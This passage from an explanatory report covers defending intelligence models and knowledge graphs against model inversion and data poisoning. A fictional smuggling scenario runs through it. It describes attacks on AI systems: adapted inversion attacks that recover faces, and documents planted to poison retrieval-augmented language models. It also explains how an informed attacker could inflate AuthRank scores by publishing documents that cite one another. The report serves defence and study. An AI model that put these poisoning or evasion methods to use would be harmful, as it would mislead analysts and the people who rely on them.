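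*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) tests defences for face recognisers more rigorously. Many of these defences are regularisers, which add a penalty or restriction during training so that the model's outputs reveal less about its inputs. Smith and colleagues first ran PPA, a standard white-box attack that searches for a face with a pretrained generator. They then adapted it by increasing the step size tenfold and using a different loss, which still gives the search a direction when the recogniser is almost certain. The figures below are for one network, ResNet-152, trained on FaceScrub. The last column gives the best result from the standard attack and two adapted ones.

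| Training | How it works | Recogniser's accuracy | Standard attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | Penalises information about the input in internal signals | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | Ties internal signals less to the input and more to the output | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| TL-DMI | Trains only the later layers on private images | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
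| MIDRE | Erases random parts of the training images | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| Trap-MID | Plants a false pattern for attacks to find | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | Makes the model overconfident, which weakens the attacker's gradients | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| MixUp | Blends pairs of images and their labels | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| Adversarial, weaker | Uses images altered to fool the model | 92.8% | 67.6% | 84.2% |
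| Adversarial, stronger | The same, with larger alterations | 89.1% | 43.0% | 63.2% |

NegLS appeared to be the best defence in the table, but it did worse against adapted attacks. It had made the private information harder for PPA to find without removing it. Its developers had tried attacks with other losses and larger steps, but not the combination that succeeded. On CelebA photographs, however, adapting the attacks raised their success against NegLS only from 34.0% to 35.9%, so the effect depends heavily on the data.

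MixUp and adversarial training have purposes other than preventing disclosure. MixUp blends images, for example 70% of Vey's photograph with 30% of the captain's, to make a model work better on new images. Adversarial training makes a model robust, or harder to fool with small, deliberate alterations. Both seemed to offer some privacy under the standard attack, but MixUp's advantage almost disappeared under the adapted attacks.

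The result for adversarial training also depended on which classifier scored the reconstructions. Smith and colleagues rescored the same images with a second classifier, which they had also trained adversarially. The standard attack's success rate rose from 43.0% to 90.1% against the more robust recogniser and fell from 82.3% to 46.3% against the undefended one. The tests with Gemini showed that neither classifier is a reliable substitute for a person, but the gap between their scores shows that a developer could mistake a weakness in the scoring classifier for privacy in the model.

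Smith and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between privacy and robustness. A robust recogniser relies on features that people can see, such as the shape of the eyes and nose, which an attacker needs to build a recognisable face. A less robust one relies more on faint patterns that mean nothing to a person. To test this, they used 16 models to fit a formula that predicts leakage from a recogniser's accuracy and robustness, then applied it to 32 others. Its typical error was 28 percentage points with the standard attack and judge, and 16 with the best attack and the robust judge.

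That is good evidence of a link between privacy and fragility, but the formula does not show that every private model must be fragile. A recogniser trained to be as easy to fool as possible leaked only 5.8% of its targets and remained 94.1% accurate on ordinary photographs. Smith and colleagues don't consider it a practical defence, and leave open whether a defence can provide both privacy and robustness. At Port Osk, a recogniser in a quay camera may need both, because smugglers could wear patterns designed to confuse it and it is the copy an enemy could most easily steal.

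### Leaving secrets out of the training data

If the agency leaves the dock worker's report out of the training data, the finished model is the same whether or not the agency has the report. For that report, this amounts to ε = 0, with no added noise and no loss of accuracy on other subjects, and it protects against attacks that nobody has tested. This holds only if the agency also removes every copy and summary of the report, and the rest of the data does not depend on it. If the report led the agency to collect a year of records on Larkmoor, a model trained on those records could still reveal the agency's interest in the company.

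The agency should therefore start with the model's task and leave out data the task does not require. A program that recognises ship types does not need the names of owners, and a face recogniser for one port does not need the face of every suspect in the country. A model that drafts reports can learn the standard form from old reports in which the names and telephone numbers have been replaced with invented ones. This approach, called data minimisation, works best for details the model does not need.

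Deleting a single triple is less reliable. In the film-genre test by Bouguerra and colleagues, the attacker could detect the gaps by using similar relations to compile a list that included 99.8% of the films with a genre. An agency can check for such traces by running link prediction on the reduced graph. If Larkmoor still ranks near the top of the companies Vey might control, the agency has to remove more of the surrounding facts or keep the graph secret.

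Removing a secret after training is harder. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish exact unlearning, which retrains the model without the record, either from scratch or from a saved earlier version, from approximate unlearning, which adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the record's influence. Approximate unlearning requires less computation but gives a weaker guarantee that the record's influence is gone. The agency should retrain the model if an informant's life depends on removing the record.

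### A separate model for each clearance

When a model needs secret data, the agency can train a separate version for each level of clearance, using only records that everyone with access to that version may read. A supply clerk who extracts all the training data from the clerks' version then learns nothing the clerk could not have looked up, and neither does a thief with the clerk's password.

This works only if no information passes from a more secret model to a less secret one. The clerks' model may absorb secrets if the agency trains it on answers or synthetic reports from the analysts' model, or starts it from a copy of that model's parameters.

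Training a separate model for each clearance level is feasible with three levels, but agencies also divide secrets into compartments, and ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations of access. It is more practical to train one model on material that all its users may read and supply the rest through retrieval that checks each user's clearance.

Leaving data out or separating models is better than any change to training when the secret is a particular fact, when many records repeat it, or when an enemy might capture the model. Private training is more useful when the model must learn from the sensitive records themselves and no single record matters much. For instance, to share a smuggling detector with an ally, the agency could train it privately on thousands of past voyages, if the ally is allowed to know the general pattern. But a model that predicts which companies Vey controls has to learn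 about Vey himself, so the agency would have to keep it on its own network, for the few analysts cleared to see his file.

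## Defences against corruption

The defences against disclosure would not stop Vey's article about the sale of Larkmoor, because it contains nothing the agency wants to hide. The agency has to decide how far to believe the article, and to be able to remove its effects if that decision is wrong.

### What to record about each fact

Both tasks require more provenance than a link to a web page. The table shows what the agency could record about the false triple (Ilse Brandt, controls, Larkmoor Trading).

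| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The shipping site's article, with a saved copy | Finding every other triple from the same site |
| Origin | The press release that the article repeats | Checking whether other articles depend on it too |
| Times | Sale on 1 March, article on 9 March, stored on 10 March | Working out what the graph contained when an analyst asked a question |
| Extraction method | The sentence, and the model and version that read it | Finding every triple from a version that turns out to be faulty |
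| Confidence | 95% that the article makes this claim, 30% that the claim is true | Telling a clearly worded lie from a likely fact |
| Later edits | On 12 March, a program merged two records for Brandt | Undoing the merge |

The two confidence figures are easy to confuse. A language model may give a near-certain score that a sentence names Brandt as the owner, but that score is no evidence that she is. The edit history also has to keep the old values, or an insider could change a triple without leaving a trace.

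### Withdrawing a source

If the agency learns that Vey paid for the article, it has to find the false triple and everything that depends on it, including inferred facts, descriptions written by a language model and reports analysts have already sent out.

For inferred facts, *Diagnosing Alternative Facts*, by De Kleer, Klenk and Feldman, proposes loading a graph's triples into an assumption-based truth maintenance system, an established type of program that records which sets of assumptions support each conclusion. For example, the conclusion that Vey's ship called at Port Osk depends on the dock worker's report, the shipping register and the tracking data. If an insurance record also names Larkmoor as the ship's owner, it can replace the register to form a second supporting set. The program then keeps the conclusion if the register is withdrawn, because the second set is still complete,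 but drops it if the dock worker's report is withdrawn, because both sets include that report.

Embeddings and fine-tuned language models have no such list, so the agency has to retrain them without the false triple. It also has to rebuild descriptions. In the thesis on building regulations, LightRAG's descriptions still contained false claims after a filter had removed the passages they came from.

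US intelligence agencies' work on Iraq included a well-known failure to withdraw a discredited report. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that a source who had described mobile weapons laboratories was a fabricator, but it did not recall his earlier report. The presidential commission that investigated the failure found that analysts used the report again in that October's National Intelligence Estimate and that it also appeared in Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations.

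### Rating the source and the report

Intelligence services have long rated sources and reports separately, which is useful because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar can tell the truth. In the scheme that NATO members use, often called the Admiralty code, a letter rates the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable). A number rates the report, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the rater cannot judge. The dock worker might be rated B because his earlier reports were mostly right. His report about Vey might be rated 3 because it is plausible but unconfirmed.

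STIX, a widely used format for sharing threat intelligence, has an optional confidence field that runs from 0 to 100. The standard gives a conversion for the number half of the Admiralty code, so that a confirmed report becomes 90, a possibly true one 50 and an improbable one 10, but it has no equivalent field for the letter. The sender also chooses the confidence figure, and an attacker can enter 100, so a recipient should keep its own rating of each sender. Senders can mark an item as revoked, but this helps only recipients who know what they derived from it. Other organisations can attach an opinion that agrees or disagrees with an item.

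### Attempts to automate the ratings

Few organisations could rate every incoming item by hand. Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018), in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, built a filter for cybersecurity posts on Reddit. Graduate students labelled 2,000 posts, and the team kept the 1,206 on which the students agreed well enough, of which 953 were credible and 253 were not. One part of the filter compared the technical terms in a post with those in credible and non-credible posts. The other used facts about the post and its author, such as the post's age and length, the reputation of any linked site, and the author's approval from other users.

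On a test set with about equal numbers of credible and non-credible posts, the filter classified 71.5% correctly. It accepted 26% of the non-credible posts and rejected 31% of the credible ones. At those rates, non-credible posts would fall from 21% of the original mix to about 9% of the accepted posts. The filter tended to rate posts as more credible if they were older or linked to reputable sites. An attacker can easily add a link to the BBC, and favouring older posts counts against warnings about new flaws.

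*KGV* (2024) treats the problem as fact-checking, and combines a language model with a knowledge graph to assess threat reports. A report about something new would be harder to assess, because the graph may contain nothing to check it against.

In *Combating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence using Provenance in Cybersecurity Knowledge Graphs*, Mitra, Piplai and colleagues added provenance to the graph itself. Their program records each report's web address, publisher, author, country, type and date, and the earlier pages it derives from. It also calculates a provenance score, which starts at 0.7 for after-action reports (detailed analyses of past attacks) and 0.3 for blogs. The score also depends on how often the publisher and author appear in the graph, so an attacker might be able to raise it by publishing a lot.

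The program links each report to the entities it mentions rather than to the triples it supports, which is a more serious problem for withdrawing facts. If the dock worker's report and the false article both mention Larkmoor, those links alone don't show which one named Vey as Larkmoor's owner. Mitra and colleagues demonstrated the system on two reports about spyware but did not test whether the scores separate true reports from false ones.

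### Ranking documents by authority

AuthRank, the system that Jia and colleagues tested on questions about Scattered Spider, ignores whether a claim sounds true and looks at how much support its source has from other documents. It adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports seldom cite each other, so a language model compares pairs of documents on similar subjects. If the newer one seems to continue the discussion in the older one, the program treats this as a citation and gives it a weight between 0 and 1. Each document then receives a score:

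score = 0.15/n + 0.85 × (sum of the shares it receives from documents that cite it)

Here n is the number of documents, and each document divides its score among those it cites, in proportion to the weights. With 300 documents, an uncited document scores 0.15/300 = 0.0005. A citation from a document that scores 0.004 and gives half its weight to this one adds 0.85 × 0.002 = 0.0017, more than three times as much. The program then reduces the scores of old documents, adds credit for the authors' earlier work and rescales the results to between 0 and 1.

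For each question, AuthRank retrieves twice as many passages as it needs, keeps the half with the highest authority scores, and gives the language model those passages with their scores. Jia and colleagues tested it on MS MARCO, a standard set of questions, planting one to five false documents per question. AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. MS MARCO doesn't include authors or dates, so the result reflects only the citation part of the score.

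The test on threat intelligence used about 300 excerpts and five main cases, with ten planted passages in each.

| Question | Planted answer | Best genuine score | Best planted score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear's country | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct (Russia) |
| What kind of organisation Fancy Bear is | Independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct (state-sponsored) |
| Lazarus Group's targets | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct (finance and cryptocurrency) |
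| Scattered Spider's purpose | Testing companies' security | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| Meaning of "Scattered Spider" | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct (criminal group) |

In a further test, an attacker declared a web domain harmless on their blog, then used it in an attack. The system repeated the claim without AuthRank, but replied that it had too little reliable information when AuthRank was used. Jia and colleagues describe the cases as "illustrative rather than statistically meaningful", which is fair for a handful of questions about mostly famous groups.

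They also assumed an attacker who did not know about the scores. An informed attacker could publish documents that build on one another. If five sites repeat Vey's paid article, the program may treat all five as citing it and raise its authority. The language model also sometimes linked planted documents to genuine ones, largely because the planted ones also contained true statements.

### A hacked source and an unknown one

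A score based on past behaviour is wrong when somebody takes over a trusted source. Khurana and colleagues cite the hacking of the Associated Press's Twitter account, which falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell 145 points in two minutes. Any sensible rating would have put the Associated Press near the top. AuthRank ranked Wikipedia as the top source for two of its four correct answers, and investigators have found Wikipedia edits linked to the Pravda network.

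The agency should therefore look for confirmation of a surprising claim even when an excellent source makes it. If the agency later learns that someone took over an account on 3 May, it can use the recorded times to withdraw what the account published from that day on and keep the rest. If nobody knows when the takeover happened, more of the account's earlier material becomes doubtful.

The opposite error is to ignore a new source who is right. When the dock worker sent his first report, he had no record, so a system like AuthRank would have given it almost no authority. This problem matters most for first reports of a new threat. Jia and colleagues acknowledge it but did not measure how often their system suppresses such reports when they are true. Credit for earlier work helps only authors who already have a record in the system. A low score is a good reason to keep a claim out of a confident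 answer, but the agency should still store the claim as a lead and show it to an analyst.

### When three reports are really one

Several weak reports can together make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Vey has sold Larkmoor, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 4 if its source would be four times as likely to publish it after a real sale as without one.

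| Independent reports | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three | 64 to 9 | 88% |

If all three reports copy one source, the second and third add nothing and the probability stays at about 31%. A program that treated Vey's original article and its five copies as independent would reach odds of 4,096 to 9, or 99.8%. Even 31% is too high if Vey wrote the original, because he would have published it whether or not he had sold the company. The articles would then be no evidence of a sale, and the analyst's estimate should stay at 10%.

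If a graph stores links between documents, a program can use them to detect reports that share an origin. The schema by Mitra and colleagues includes such a link, "wasDerivedFrom", which joins a web page to an earlier page it used. The program can follow these links back from each report on Larkmoor and count the separate origins, and it would find only one for Vey's six articles.

Writers often leave out where they got a story, so the program also needs indirect signs of copying, such as the same unusual mistake or sites that share an owner. In the VirusTotal incident, the identical compile times were one such sign. *GPE* (2026), a benchmark for fact-checking with poisoned evidence, includes a graph that merges duplicate documents and connects each source to all the claims it appears under. The graph is meant to support future research on reused evidence, so it does not yet show how many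 hidden copies this approach would catch.

Secrecy makes the problem harder for intelligence services. An allied service may confirm the dock worker's story without naming its informant, who may be the same dock worker. The two services could in principle compare encrypted identifiers to find out whether they share a source, but this would not reveal whether two different informants heard the story from the same captain.

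### Keeping rival accounts apart

Most of these methods are for deciding which claim to believe. DARPA's AIDA programme instead tried to keep conflicting claims and build several hypotheses from them. The call for proposals, *Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA)* (2017), warns that analysts who examine each kind of source separately often settle on one interpretation too early, and that combining their results can produce a false consensus.

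An AIDA system records the confidence and provenance of every claim and marks claims that exclude each other. It then assembles claims into hypotheses, each free of contradictions. In one hypothesis about Larkmoor, Vey owns the company and its ship carries weapons. In another, Brandt has bought the company and Vey has nothing to do with the ship. The system may discard a hypothesis that results from misreading a source, but not one that is merely improbable. DARPA expected a consistent disinformation campaign to show up as a separate hypothesis, so an analyst might see the story that Vey wants people to believe.

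Hypotheses also influence how the system interprets new material. In DARPA's example, a program identifies a tank on a road in a picture, but other evidence suggests that the road is a river. The program then reanalyses the picture, treating a boat as more likely. A planted hypothesis could similarly distort the interpretation of genuine evidence. DARPA partly guarded against this by requiring the system to keep the first interpretation alongside the second.

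OPERA, one of several such systems, was built by Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Southern California and handled text, speech, images and video. It combined hand-written rules, which found fewer facts but made fewer mistakes, with trained models that found more. It then grouped mentions of the same entity across documents and generated hypotheses that an analyst could inspect and retract. In their final report, *OPERA*, Bisk and Chalupsky (2023) explain that errors could accumulate, since one wrong entity can spoil an event, then the links between documents and finally a hypothesis. If three such steps were each right 90% of the time, all three would be right only 73% of the time. They add that engineering and integration often mattered more to the system's performance than the research problems.

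A second team, GAIA, included researchers from five universities. *GAIA* (Freedman, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team delivered to the Air Force Research Laboratory software for the full task of finding conflicting claims. *GraphAide* (2024), which answers questions using a language model and a graph, reuses some of GAIA's work.

NIST evaluated the teams in 2019, 2020 and 2022. The last round, described in NIST's *TAC Streaming Multimedia KBP for AIDA Phase 3 Evaluation Plan V1.4* (2022), used about 2,000 documents on COVID-19 in English, Spanish and Russian, containing only text and images. The original call had specified at least 100,000 items per scenario. In one task, systems received a claim about the pandemic and had to return a ranked list of other claims, each labelled as supporting it, refuting it or merely related to it.

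The scoring rewarded variety by giving a claim points for each correct detail missing from the claims above it in the list. The main parts of the statement were worth 32 points each, the person making it 16, and its date 1. A completely new claim could earn up to 119.5 points, while the same claim from a different person could earn at most 23.5. A system that returned six versions of Vey's article would therefore score much lower than one that also found the dock worker's account.

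Assessors checked whether a document supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. This suited DARPA's aim of showing the claims in the sources, but it means a high score does not show that a system can spot a lie, or that analysts who see several hypotheses are harder to deceive. The documents also contained conflicting claims about a real event, which is an easier test than text written to mislead these particular systems.

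AIDA's data format stores an entity as a cluster of separate mentions, so someone who finds that a program has confused Anton Vey with Anna Vey can split the cluster. Any intelligence graph could adopt this feature. Keeping every hypothesis is harder at scale. Twenty independent disputes with two sides each allow over a million combinations, and the system has to choose which few to show first. That choice depends on the same uncertain confidence figures as before.

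### Controlling changes to the graph

Write permissions stop an insider, or a thief with an ordinary account, from editing the graph directly, but they have no effect on articles that the agency's own programs collect. The agency should restrict deletions most tightly, because in Zhang and colleagues' tests on TransE, chosen deletions did more damage than a larger number of chosen additions. It could require a second person to approve each deletion, and mark triples as withdrawn instead of erasing them. The tests did not include such rules, so they show only the harm that the rules might prevent.

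Staged admission is meant to keep out planted reports. New triples go into a holding area, where analysts can see them marked as unconfirmed, but the system does not use them for training or ordinary answers until they pass a check. *GURU* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a graph built from software manuals and videos, in which candidate claims are stored with their evidence before they enter the main graph. Its automatic checks confirm that records are well formed and that links lead to real objects. Vey's article would pass both checks, so someone still has to compare the claim with the evidence.

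The best support for staged admission comes from two experiments on Graph RAG. A list of registered documents stopped most of the attacks in the thesis on building regulations, and trust labels roughly halved GRAGPoison's success on general questions. In both experiments, the defenders already knew which documents were genuine. A waiting period should also help against false Wikipedia edits timed to coincide with a snapshot, because the agency can compare the snapshot with the corrected article. The delay means the *Sable Tern* may have unloaded before anyone confirms the report about it.

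Capping the number of facts each source can add can slow an attack that needs many of them. ROAR came close to its best results with 50 to 100 planted facts. If a source could add only five unconfirmed facts about any one entity each month, an attacker would need 10 to 20 sources to plant that many within a month. Needing that many sources would inconvenience Vey but would probably be a minor expense for a state.

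The agency can test these controls by inventing harmless false reports, sending them through the normal channels and seeing whether they get into the graph. If three of 20 such reports get in, the estimated failure rate is 15%, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Staff have to track the invented reports carefully and remove them before an analyst relies on one.

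A second kind of test is to ask the system questions with known answers after each update. This can reveal an attack that shifts an embedding even when every triple looks reasonable. The questions have to cover the entities an attacker would choose, because ROAR hardly changed the answers to questions without its chosen pattern. A test set about ships in general could miss an attack aimed at Larkmoor.

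Rolling back to a saved version limits the damage from a successful attack. Restoring last month's graph removes any false triple added since then, but it also removes every true one added in that time, so withdrawing a single source is usually better if the provenance is good enough. Saved versions matter most when a shared embedding has been poisoned, because provenance cannot trace the poisoning. The partners could return to the last version they trust and retrain it, leaving out a different partner each time, to see whose absence removes the error. With five partners, this takes five training runs and the cooperation of the server's operator.

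Human review can catch false claims that are well formed and come from a respectable source, but only if the reviewer looks beyond the text. The ten professionals who judged fake threat reports by their text alone did no better than guessing. A reviewer of the article about Larkmoor should look for a payment or ask the company register who filed the papers. Such checks take hours, so the agency has to reserve them for triples that would change an important answer. The sale of Larkmoor is one, because accepting it would break the link between Vey and Port Osk.

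Checks on the graph do not stop ROAR's bait evidence because it never enters the graph. A reviewer can ask whether the answer would change without the most conspicuous clue. If it would, the analyst needs other evidence.
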